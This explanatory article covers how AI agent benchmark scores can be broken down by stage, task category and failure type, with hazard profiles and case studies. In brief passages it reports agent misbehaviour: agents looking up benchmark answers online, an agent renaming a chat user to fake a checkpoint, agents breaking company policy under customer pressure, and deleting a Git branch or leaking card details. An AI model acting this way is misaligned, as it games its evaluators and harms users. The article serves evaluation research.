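# Where AI agents fail: breaking benchmark scores down by stage and by category

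## What does a benchmark's single score tell you?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as running code or using a browser. Developers and researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent has completed each one. A task may take anywhere from a few steps to several thousand, but the published result is usually a single number, the share of attempts in which the agent completed the whole task. Researchers can also break that number down by where in a task agents fail, which kinds of task they fail on, and what mistakes they make.

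### One bug, one run

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works through an example of an ordinary software task. An agent has to fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password field. It gets a description of the bug and a copy of the code. It then has to find the file that checks passwords, edit it, and run the tests.

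A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness (many papers call it a scaffold), builds the model's input, carries out the commands the model writes, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and the record is the saved sequence of the agent's messages, actions and observations, also commonly called a log, transcript, trace or trajectory. After the run, a grader scores the result. For bug fixes, the grader is normally a set of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from popular Python projects, a fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no working test breaks. The agent's closing message does not affect the score. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which can announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in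 the database.

The word "harness" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. An evaluation harness is the larger system that starts the runs, saves the records and calls the grader. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reserves "scaffold" for the software around the model and "harness" for this larger system.

### Computing the success rate, and using it

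The success rate is the fraction of runs that complete the whole task. An agent that tries 50 bugs once each and fixes 31 has a success rate of 62%.

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so careful evaluators run each task several times and choose how to score the results. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent fixes a given bug in 75% of runs, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A customer-service agent has to work every time, so pass^k suits it better. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care more about pass@k.

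A single score is useful for ranking agents, because a table of twenty figures gives no order until someone decides how to weigh them. It also helps track progress. Anthropic's guide reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% within one year. A single score can also serve as a threshold. For regression tests, which check that an agent still handles everything it used to handle, the guide recommends a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that any drop is a warning.

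A benchmark score, though, ranks a model and a harness working together. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares models on a harder bug-fixing benchmark in two harnesses. GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and 50.7% in OpenAI's own Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano went from 37.4% to 52.1%, which moved it from just behind GPT-5.4-mini to just ahead. The gaps of about one point between the two models are weak evidence of which is better, while changing the harness raised each model's score by roughly ten times as much.

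### Three questions the number leaves open

Suppose the agent working on the login bug opens the right file and adds a line that rejects an empty password. A request with no password value at all, which programmers call null, still gets through. The agent declares the bug fixed and stops without ever running the tests. The grader tries both cases, the null test fails, and the run scores zero.

To say where this run failed, someone has to divide the task into stages. Stages are ordered parts of the task, each with a condition that can be checked, and the test of that condition is a checkpoint. Here the stages could be finding the fault (the agent opened the file that contains it), repairing it (both password tests pass) and leaving the rest intact (all the older tests still pass). The run passed the first checkpoint and failed the second, so its first failed stage is the repair. That result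 depends on how the designer chose to define the stages. If the second stage had been "the agent edited the file", the same run would have passed it and failed later. Once the stages are defined, an evaluator can compute the stage hazard, which is the share of runs reaching a stage that fail there.

A failure's category is the kind of task the agent failed. It depends only on the task, so evaluators can assign it before any agent starts work. The task in this example is a security bug, or a login bug if evaluators sort by part of the system. The test cases that share a category form a slice of the benchmark, and if the slice is small, a sharp drop in performance on it may hardly change the overall score.

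The failure type labels the kind of mistake the agent made. In this run, the agent stopped too early, without checking its work. A person or another model has to read the record to learn that, because the test result and the category don't show it.

So one failed run is a repair failure (its stage), a security failure (its category) and a premature stop (its failure type). None of these labels follows from the others. If the agent gave its editing tool the wrong file path in another run on the same bug, only the failure type would change. The labels are also useful to different people. A developer may be able to fix a premature stop by adding an instruction to run the tests, whereas a company that wants an agent for security work mostly needs to know the category.

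Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch, a line of development in the project's version history. Both agents score zero. Kirgis and colleagues also report a measured case from τ-Bench Airline, where agents handle requests from a simulated airline customer under a written company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but on tasks where the customer pushes for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give way and break the policy. The factor of four is rough because it rests on 13 tasks and a language model's reading of the records, but the difference would matter to a company choosing between the two models.

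*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy also cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper measures an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For example, two agents could both score 50%. One solves the same half of the tasks in every run, so its average consistency is 1. The other solves every task in half its runs, so its average is 0. Sorting tasks into categories might explain the first agent's failures, but it cannot explain the second's, because that agent fails equally often on every task. Real agents lie in between. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists one with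 50.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.55, and another with 49.9% and 0.67.

### Partial credit is still one number

Partial credit makes a pass-or-fail score less harsh by giving points for progress. If the login task has three checkpoints, a run that clears one could earn a third of a point. Many graders use some version of this. Anthropic describes binary scoring, where every check must pass; weighted scoring, where the combined score must reach a threshold; and mixtures of the two.

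Partial credit helps when agents rarely complete whole tasks. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, agents often pass some subtasks but hardly ever finish a whole problem. A score based on subtasks can distinguish between agents whose success rates are all near zero.

But a single score does not show where runs fail. Here are two invented agents, each with 100 runs on tasks like the login bug. A run that fails one stage gets no credit for later stages.

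| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that complete the task | 40 | 40 |
| Runs that fail first at finding the fault | 30 | 0 |
| Runs that fail first at repairing it | 0 | 60 |
| Runs that fail first at leaving the rest intact | 30 | 0 |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Average share of checkpoints passed | 60% | 60% |

Agent A needs better search and more care with existing code. Agent B always finds the fault but gets the repair wrong in 60 of 100 runs. The two agents have the same success rate. They also have the same partial-credit score, because Agent A's runs that cleared two checkpoints offset its runs that cleared none. Averaging over checkpoints discards their order, and it mixes categories and failure types as much as the success rate does.

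The average also depends on how strictly the grader judges each checkpoint. Snorkel AI has a current leaderboard for a benchmark that measures how code quality holds up when AI systems work on the code. It counts how many of 196 checkpoints each system solves under three criteria. GPT-6 Astra, in the Codex harness at its highest effort setting, solves 32 checkpoints (16.33%) under the "strict" criterion and 136 (69.39%) under the "core" criterion.

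### Current practice: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, runs many agents on many benchmarks under common conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000.

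HAL standardises the software that runs and grades agents. A developer supplies one function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's evaluation harness sets up an isolated environment, copies in the files, enforces time limits, saves every call to the model, counts tokens and dollars, and passes the answer to the benchmark's grader. It spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of the models they evaluated in the same harness.

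Besides accuracy, HAL reports how much each evaluation cost in dollars and how many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) it used. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site, two agents share the top SciCode score of 9.2%, but evaluating the one built on OpenAI's o3 cost $111.11, while evaluating the other, built on o4-mini in a different harness, cost $1.74. The leaderboard lists every result by model and harness together because the harness can change which model scores higher. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a harness made for that benchmark. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%, according to Princeton University's *Claude Code* page. Manual grading then raised Opus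 4.5's score to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

The HAL team could not tell from accuracy and cost what had happened inside a run, so they also inspected the records. A web benchmark gives the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks the user's credit card details. Some successes were also suspect, because agents had searched for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. After spending about $1,000 on runs with the official harness for τ-Bench, the team discovered from the records that its worked examples included actual test tasks, and they threw those results out.

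To read records in bulk, the researchers used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches for behaviour that matches a written description, or rubric. Six rubrics covered broken instructions, failed tool calls, obstacles in the environment, shortcuts, self-correction and checking of results. On two of the three benchmarks in the main analysis, agents violated an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed runs. But a behaviour can be common in failed runs without being the reason they failed. On SciCode, failed tool calls appeared in 98% of failed runs and in every successful one.

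Kirgis and colleagues, several of whom also built HAL, go further and argue that no agent evaluation is credible without this kind of reading. Their main example is again τ-Bench Airline, where they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they excluded those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some rise was inevitable, because they began their search for errors with tasks that nearly every agent failed. The result is persuasive because they then checked the tasks by hand.

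Kirgis and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that designers should simply build better benchmarks. Their reply is that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that only outcomes matter in the real world. They answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depended on a quirk of the test is a poor guide to that behaviour. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which of two agents did better on a fixed set of sound tasks. The third is that the language models used to read the records make mistakes, and long records are expensive to process. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the method is imperfect but argue that spotting a specific behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out the task.

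HAL's maintainers have since paused adding new models to the leaderboard to work on reliability. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about CORE-Bench, that a benchmark can still provide information about efficiency, reliability, shortcuts and the relative importance of model and harness after accuracy on it has reached its ceiling.

HAL's rubrics sort runs by behaviour, not by stage. Kapoor and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether correcting a flagged mistake would have made the run succeed or only exposed the next failure. To find out, they would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error and continue the task from there, which was beyond their computing budget.

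## How is failure measured stage by stage?

Measuring failure stage by stage starts with choosing the stages. As the login bug showed, this choice can change where a run appears to fail. Once the stages are fixed, the remaining step is to count the failures at each one.

### Dividing a task

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) is a useful early example. It simulates a small software company, with internal websites and colleagues played by a language model, and gives agents 175 office tasks to do there. Each task has a list of checkpoints, each worth some number of points. In one task, the agent has to get a piece of server software running, and a program checks whether the agent has copied the code, built the binary and launched the server.

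A checkpoint can test the state of the environment, such as whether a server is responding, or the agent's actions, such as whether it opened a particular page. Xu and colleagues used both. An agent can pass a state test by any method that works. Testing actions can confirm a step that leaves no trace, such as reading a document, but it may fail an agent that found another valid route. Agents can also pass a checkpoint without doing the work. In one run, the agent couldn't find the right person to ask in the company chat, so it renamed another user to that person's name. It would have passed a checkpoint that tested only for a message to someone with that name.

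In TheAgentCompany, half of a task's score is the share of points earned, and a run gets the other half only if it passes every checkpoint. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the paper but now an old one, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%, which implies that it earned about 48% of the points on average. This partial credit ignores the order of the checkpoints. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lists AgentBoard and WebCanvas, two other early benchmarks with similar aims. AgentBoard added hand-written subgoals and a progress rate, and WebCanvas scored the key states an agent reached on the web.

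The second example does use order. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, tested assistants that operate a simulated phone. In one scenario, the user asks for a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The agent turns the cellular service on.
2. It looks up the contact.
3. It calls the tool that sends messages.
4. The right message to the right number appears in the phone's database.

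Milestones 1 and 2 can come in either order, but both must come before 3, and 3 must come before 4. This structure is a directed acyclic graph, a set of items joined by "must come before" arrows that never lead back to their start. The grader searches for the best match between milestones and conversation turns that respects the arrows. A graph is fairer to agents than a fixed list, but it makes it harder to count failures by stage. If an agent does neither 1 nor 2, neither is naturally the first failure, so the evaluator has to choose an order for reporting or treat the pair as one stage.

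Lu and colleagues also defined minefields, which are events that must not happen. In one scenario, the agent has no way to learn the current time, so calling the tool that computes time differences is a minefield because the agent would have to invent a number. GPT-4 called the tool and scored zero for the whole run.

Some newer benchmarks fix the order of stages completely. In *I2O2I-Nav*, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026) sent simulated robots on missions with four stages: leave a building, travel to a distant point outdoors, enter another building, and find an object inside it. The robot starts each stage from wherever it ended the last one, and the evaluator stops the mission at the first failed stage. This makes it clear which stage failed first, but not how the robot would have done in the remaining stages.

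*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend one software feature over 2 to 10 successive requests, and hidden tests check the code after each request. When an agent fails a stage, nobody tells it or restores the code, and the next request builds on the code it left. So a run can fail one stage and pass a later one.

A stage can also matter without being a prerequisite for the next. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on high energy physics, distinguishes gating stages from others. An agent that fails a gating stage gets no credit for any later stage, while one that does poorly on another stage loses credit only for that stage. Suppose a task has three equally weighted stages, and a run earns full credit on the first and third but half credit on the second. If the second stage is not a gate, the run scores (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 83%. If it is a gate and half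 credit falls below its threshold, the run loses the third stage's credit too. In a stage-by-stage count, only required stages belong in the chain. If agents may legitimately skip a stage, its pass rate should be reported separately so that skipping it isn't counted as a failure.

Stages may also run in parallel. *FDE-Bench*, by Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), has agents write the configuration that turns application code into a running service. The grader first checks that the software builds, then that the service starts and stays up. It then checks two independent requirements: behaviour (the service responds correctly) and conformance (it respects the specification, for instance on how many copies should run). The score is 0.25 × (b + br + bre + brc), where b, r, e and c equal 1 if the build, readiness, behaviour and conformance checks pass and 0 if they don't. A run that fails only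 on behaviour scores 0.75. A run that fails both behaviour and conformance has no single first failed stage unless someone ranks the two checks, and that ranking raises the failure count of the check placed first.

Stage failure rates also depend on when the checks run. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) follows TheAgentCompany's design and checks everything after the agent has finished. If the final file is correct, the grader also credits the earlier "read inputs" checkpoint, even when the expected keyword is missing from the record. That is sensible for scoring, but it means that only runs with a wrong final file can fail the early checkpoint over a missing keyword, so the early stage's failure rate partly measures success at the end. *ProductWebBench* (2026), where agents build and edit websites, retests every milestone an agent has passed after each later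 edit. An agent can therefore fail a milestone it passed earlier, and the evaluator has to say whether "passed" means passed once or still passing at the end.

Some requirements don't belong to any single stage. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, has separate checks for each stage, for the final result, and for constraints that hold throughout, such as a spending cap. An agent could break the cap at any point, so it is better to report such a failure separately than to assign it to a stage.

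### From counts to a hazard profile

Once the stages are in order, the arithmetic needs only counts. Let N₀ be the number of runs that start, and Nₖ the number that pass every stage from 1 to k. The conditional success at stage k is the share of runs that pass it among those that passed everything before it:

Cₖ = Nₖ / Nₖ₋₁

The stage hazard is 1 − Cₖ, the share of runs reaching stage k that fail there. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people live or machines last. There, the hazard is the risk of failing at a given time among those that have lasted until then. The hazard profile lists the hazard for each stage and the number of runs that reached it.

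The success rate is the product of the conditional successes. With four stages:

N₄/N₀ = (N₁/N₀) × (N₂/N₁) × (N₃/N₂) × (N₄/N₃)

Every count except the first and last cancels. Shu and colleagues state this identity and note that it does not assume the stages are independent. That assumption is unnecessary because each factor already takes account of the earlier stages. They also note that if no run reaches a stage, its conditional success is undefined. Writing zero would suggest that agents had tried the stage and failed.

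Here are two invented agents, each with 100 runs at a four-stage task.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X: runs still passing | 90 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| Agent X: stage hazard | 10% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| Agent X: share of its 60 failures | 17% | 75% | 7% | 2% |
| Agent Y: runs still passing | 80 | 63 | 50 | 40 |
| Agent Y: stage hazard | 20% | 21% | 21% | 20% |
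| Agent Y: share of its 60 failures | 33% | 28% | 22% | 17% |

Both agents succeed 40% of the time. Agent X fails at stage 2 in half of the runs that reach it and does well at the other stages, so a developer would look at stage 2 first. Agent Y loses about a fifth of its runs at every stage, so no stage is an obvious place to start. The cause may be something general, such as careless reading of instructions.

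Real profiles have smaller counts. Shu and colleagues ran 174 full missions with each of two systems that use the same navigation models. One is a fixed chain, which moves to the next stage when the navigation model proposes that it has finished. The other, the MODULAR-Agent, has a vision-language model check each such proposal and allows a limited number of new attempts. The published percentages imply these counts:

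| | Left the building | Reached the outdoor goal | Entered the target building | Found the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain: missions still passing (of 174) | 52 | 35 | 10 | 2 |
| Fixed chain: stage hazard | 70% | 33% | 71% | 80% |
| MODULAR-Agent: missions still passing (of 174) | 79 | 63 | 33 | 7 |
| MODULAR-Agent: stage hazard | 55% | 20% | 48% | 79% |

The success rate rose from 1.15% to 4.02%. The profile shows that the improvement came before the final search, which both systems fail about four times in five. The last column is based on little data. The fixed chain's 80% failure rate there comes from ten missions, two of which succeeded.

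The product formula works only if every task has the same stages. In FeatureArc, all 73 tasks have a second stage, but only 57 have a third and 34 a fourth. Dividing the runs that passed stage 3 by all the runs that passed stage 2 would count every successful run of a two-stage task as a failure at stage 3. The denominator must contain only runs whose task has the stage being measured. After that correction, the rates no longer multiply to the overall success rate, so a separate profile for each task length is cleaner.

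Success must also mean the same thing as passing every stage. It does not in the evaluation by Wang and colleagues, which tests the whole feature again at the end. Of their ten agents' 730 runs, 525 failed at least one stage, but 14 of those passed the final test. The other 205 runs passed every stage, but the published rates imply that about 11 of them failed the final test. Multiplying the conditional rates would give 28.1%, the share of runs that passed every stage, while the reported success rate is 28.5%. The two figures are close because the two errors happen to nearly cancel. An evaluator can make the product equal the success rate by making the final test the last stage, provided that runs that failed an earlier stage but passed the final test are reported on a separate line.

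Testing only the latest addition is much less reliable. Of 273 runs that passed the last stage's tests, 69 failed the test of the whole feature.

### Hazards and shares of failures

A stage's hazard and its share of all failures measure different things. Agent Y has the same hazard at stages 1 and 4, but it fails 20 times at stage 1 and 10 times at stage 4 because twice as many runs reach stage 1. Someone who saw only the shares would conclude that Agent Y is worst at stage 1.

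Published breakdowns often give each stage's share of failures. Ding and colleagues report that readiness, where the service has to start and stay up, is the largest failure stage in FDE-Bench, with 110 of 313 failed runs (35%). The hazard, which is the fraction of runs reaching a stage that fail there, is far lower for readiness, between 11.6% and 13.1%. Seven models each tried 136 tasks, which makes 952 runs. Since readiness is the largest group, at most 110 runs can have failed earlier at the build, so between 842 and 952 runs reached readiness.

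Any count of failures by stage is skewed toward early stages, because every run reaches the first one. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark for robot tasks, 264 tests had a single most common failure stage, and in 65% of them it was the first. The first stage would be the most common in some of these tests even if every stage were equally hard. The paper allows for this by comparing its results with a baseline in which agents fail at random but more often at early positions.

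Shares are still the right measure for a team deciding which records to read, because they show what fraction of failed runs stopped at each stage. The hazard is a better measure of how an agent performs once it reaches a stage. Neither measure alone shows how much repairing a stage would change the overall score, because the rescued runs still have to pass every later stage.

### Survivors are a selected group

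A stage's hazard measures failure only among the runs that reached that stage. Those runs are rarely typical of all runs, so it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion when comparing two agents' profiles.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, each task has two stages. Agent P passes stage 1 on all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, then completes 45 of the easy ones. Agent Q passes stage 1 on every task, then completes 46 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones.

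| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass stage 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Runs that complete the task | 45 | 71 |
| Stage 1 hazard | 50% | 0% |
| Stage 2 hazard | 10% | 29% |
| Stage 2 hazard on easy tasks | 10% | 8% |
| Stage 2 hazard on hard tasks | undefined | 50% |

Agent Q's stage 2 hazard is almost three times Agent P's. Someone choosing an agent for stage 2 work might pick P on that basis, although Q completes more tasks in both groups. Q looks worse because it reached stage 2 on 50 hard tasks that P had already failed.

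Later stages can look easier than they are when an agent's pass rate counts only the tasks on which it cleared the earlier stages, because those tasks suited the agent from the start. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests 17 combinations of model and harness on tasks at five levels and computes how often each combination passes a level after clearing all the earlier ones. In one of its two trials, the median of this conditional rate rises from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. The paper notes that agents also carry forward experience from the levels they have cleared, so the rates combine this effect with that of selection. One combination has a conditional rate of 100% at the fifth level, but it cleared all the earlier levels on only two tasks, and its overall pass rate at the fifth level is the lowest of the 17.

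One remedy is to compare agents on the same tasks. Both P and Q reached stage 2 on the 50 easy tasks. P failed five of them at this stage and Q failed four, which suggests they are about equal at stage 2. But this comparison covers only easy tasks, so it cannot show how P would do at stage 2 of a hard task.

Wang and colleagues use a version of this to study what happens after an agent fails a stage. Across all runs, agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that gap could arise because agents fail more often on hard tasks, so the researchers kept only the 109 combinations of task and stage in which some runs had passed the previous stage and others had failed it, and gave each combination equal weight. The rates became 72.6% and 29.0%. The gap shrank by only about four points, so differences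 between tasks explain little of it. The matched runs still differed in their code and conversation history, and weaker agents are more likely to be in the group that had just failed.

The stronger remedy is to start both agents from the same intermediate state. For P and Q, the evaluator would prepare hard tasks with stage 1 already complete and have both agents attempt stage 2. Any difference would then come from the agents. This takes more work, because someone has to save or build the states, and the choice of state affects the result. Shu and colleagues distinguish starting a robot at a prescribed position from replaying the exact position where an earlier stage ended. A prescribed starting state may be easier than any state an agent would reach on its own.

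When each stage was tested separately, the MODULAR-Agent left the building in 45.5% of attempts, reached the outdoor goal in 76%, entered the building in 51% and found the object in 40.5%. Multiplied together, these rates give 7.1%, compared with the 4.0% it achieved on full missions. Shu and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to chaining the stages together, since the separate tests had different starting positions, difficulty and use of the budget. Multiplying these rates also assumes that the stages are independent, an assumption the product of the Cₖ does not need. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes the point theoretically: a limit on the error rate that holds on average for standalone inputs need not hold for the states that earlier stages produce. To guarantee the whole chain, each stage's limit has to hold from every correct state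 in which the stage could begin.

### Runs that hit a limit

Evaluators cap the time, steps or tokens an agent can use, and some runs reach the cap in the middle of a stage. Suppose 50 runs reach a stage, and the agent passes it in 25, fails in 15, and reaches the cap in 10. If the ten capped runs count as failures, the stage's hazard is 50%. If all ten would have passed with more time, it should be 30%. Dropping them gives 15/40, or 37.5%, but assumes that they would have passed at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful because struggling agents usually take longer.

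Survival analysis treats runs that are cut off before they fail as censored. Similarly, a patient who leaves a medical study counts as alive up to the last visit, with no outcome recorded after that. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis to agents and reports restricted mean survival time, the average time before an event, counted only up to a fixed horizon. Standard censoring methods assume that runs cut off at a given moment faced the same risk as those that continued.

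Most benchmarks count a cut-off as a failure. Shu and colleagues fail the unfinished stage but keep the credit for earlier ones. Counting a cut-off as a failure is reasonable if the limit is part of the task, as when a company needs an answer within ten minutes. The hazard then measures failure within the budget, not what the agent could do without that limit. *SpecPath* (2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents, since a timeout can turn nearly finished work into a failure. It treats the budget as part of the agent's configuration and compares results only within one configuration.

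The effect of automatically failing timed-out runs depends on what those runs had achieved. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the graders test whatever state the agent left behind. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of the timed-out runs they grade pass, and automatic failure would have misclassified these. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 518 of 660 unresolved runs ended at the 90-minute limit, but most of them were far from done. Their average score ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 across models, and a run needed 0.95 to count as resolved. More time might not have helped. In *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgements about scientific ideas, the agent in most incomplete runs looped until it used up its budget.

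In other cases the limit itself causes the failures. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) lengthened a chain of tool calls while keeping the token limit fixed at 128,000. Success was 91.2% with 2 calls, 87.5% with 6 and 85.0% with 14, but 0% with 30, because every run ran out of tokens by the 23rd call. A profile of those runs would show a sharp drop somewhere before the thirtieth call, and a larger limit would move it. The cut-offs also produced misleading labels. Because the grader checked tool selection early, it marked 849 failures as selection errors, although the agent had made no call in any of them and 838 had hit the cap on output length.

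Where a failure is recorded also depends on whether the budget covers the whole run or one stage. The MODULAR-Agent had 800 actions and 15 minutes for an entire mission. If a robot wanders for 12 minutes before leaving the first building and then runs out of time during the final search, the profile records a failure at stage 4. Wang and colleagues allow four hours for each stage, so a slow start does not reduce the time available for later stages.

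Rescoring runs under different time limits shows how far a result depends on the limit. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents that write tools for finding bugs, rescored existing runs as if the limit had been 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes. It counted runs unfinished at each cut-off as unsuccessful and kept all 300 tasks in the denominator, so the five success rates are directly comparable. The method needs no new runs, but it cannot show what would happen beyond the longest limit. It also assumes that an agent given ten minutes would have worked in the same way as one given fifty.

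The agent is not at fault when the testing software crashes. Shu and colleagues rerun such cases, and *SpecPath* allows up to three attempts when the model provider's limits interrupt a run. The Terminal-Bench analysis excludes crashed runs, which were about 27% of all trials. With so many trials removed, the evaluator should check whether crashes were more common on long tasks, because the remaining runs would then underrepresent those tasks.

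### Other names for the same thing

Few papers about agents use the term "hazard profile." Shu and colleagues refer to stage-conditional success, and *Continual Learning Exam* refers to conditional pass rates. Both terms mean Cₖ, so the hazard at each stage is 1 − Cₖ. Survival usually means the share of runs still passing after a given stage, which is Nₖ/N₀ when all tasks have the same stages.

The continuation rate in FeatureArc is slightly different. It pools the second and later stages into a single pass rate, counting only runs with no earlier failure. In the four-stage example above, the rate is (45 + 41 + 40)/(90 + 45 + 41), or 72%, for Agent X and 79% for Agent Y. Pooling hides the fact that almost all of Agent X's failures after stage 1 are at stage 2.

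Businesses often call this kind of table a funnel, and use it to count how many website visitors go on to buy something. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) uses the term for how it produces test tasks. Its pipeline recorded 1,014 agent runs, turned 959 of them into task specifications and accepted 710, which is 74% of the specifications and 70% of the recorded runs. The paper also reports 1,845 tasks from 2,051 runs, about 90%, but warns against comparing this figure with the funnel because those 2,051 runs had already passed the earlier checks.

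## What have stage breakdowns found in recent benchmarks?

Three 2026 benchmarks, covering clinical data analysis, software deployment and robot control, publish enough counts to compare stages by hazard as well as by share of failures. In each, the stage or kind of stage with the most failures differs from the one with the highest hazard, although the hazards in the deployment benchmark are almost tied.

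### Clinical data analysis

*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions about the hospital records of real patients, with identifying details removed. In one task, the agent must build models that predict which patients will get worse, using only evidence from the first 24 hours of an admission. The agent receives tables, doctors' notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds for a target patient and a comparison group. It has to work out which hospital admission, intensive care stay or examination each record belongs to. It then submits an answer and the intermediate files behind it, such as the table of patients it analysed.

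The evaluator checks six things in a fixed order: whether the files are complete and readable, whether the agent used the right patient, episode and time window, whether the analysis is valid, and whether the answer is correct. The breakdown covers 1,010 runs from ten agents on 101 tasks. The agents are GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, each in five harnesses.

| Stage | Runs reaching it | Runs failing there | Hazard |
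|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,010 | 78 | 7.7% |
| Patient | 932 | 33 | 3.5% |
| Episode | 899 | 840 | 93.4% |
| Time window | 59 | 2 | 3.4% |
| Analysis | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| Final answer | 0 | – | undefined |

The agents could write working code. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, at least 98% of runs in every harness finished and produced a submission that the software accepted. The mistakes that Zhu and colleagues inspected came from linking records, so they changed the data before the agent computed any statistics. In one task design, agents attached the same chest X-ray to several admissions. In another, 33 of 60 submissions duplicated episodes.

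The analysis stage has an even higher hazard than the episode stage, since all 57 runs that reached it failed. With so few runs, zero passes would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 5% if the runs were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the same agents attempted the same tasks. The stage is also easier to fail because it combines several requirements, including the choice of comparison group and the use of raw evidence. The episode stage stopped 83% of all runs, and Zhu and colleagues call it the principal bottleneck. But because every run that passed it failed the analysis, these counts do not show that choosing the right episodes would have produced any complete successes.

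No run passed every stage, but 5.4% of the final answers (55 runs) were right. The evaluator compares each answer with the reference even if the run failed an earlier stage. All 55 runs appear to come from one task design, in which the answer is a label for a pattern in the data. An agent can analyse the wrong set of events and still give the right label. Zhu and colleagues could not tell whether these agents were lucky or whether many different sets of events would have led to the same label.

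One control experiment suggests that the label may be easy to guess. Without access to the patient data, GPT-5.6-Luna still answered five of the 32 admission-level tasks correctly and Gemini-3.7-Flash answered six, and neither got any other tasks right. The task design with the 55 right answers has six tasks, all at admission level. The totals suggest, but do not prove, that these are the tasks the models solved without the data. If so, the answer can be guessed from the question alone.

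Zhu and colleagues warn that first failures depend on the order of the evaluator's checks and do not count independent causes. The same 55 runs each count once, as an episode failure, but they also failed the time and analysis checks. So at least 55 runs had a fault in their time alignment, although the profile shows only two first failures there. If the evaluator had tested the analysis before the episode, all 55 would have counted as analysis failures. The order it uses makes sense because the choice of episode determines which data the later steps work on, so one wrong choice can cause several later checks to fail.

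Zhu and colleagues also looked for the episode problem by rating how much episode linking each task demands and comparing the ratings with the rate of full success across 600 runs. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower (95% interval 10 to 30) for each standard deviation increase in episode demands, while demands involving patients and time had no clear association with it. They describe this analysis as exploratory. The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because every full success by these ten agents came from three of the benchmark's 20 task designs. Anything else that sets those three apart could produce the same result.

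Those three designs are all prediction tasks, and the breakdown excludes prediction tasks because their grading reports do not show every stage. The agents met every requirement in 83 of 250 prediction runs, or 33%. The hazard profile therefore covers only tasks on which these agents never fully succeeded, and the benchmark already favours difficult tasks.

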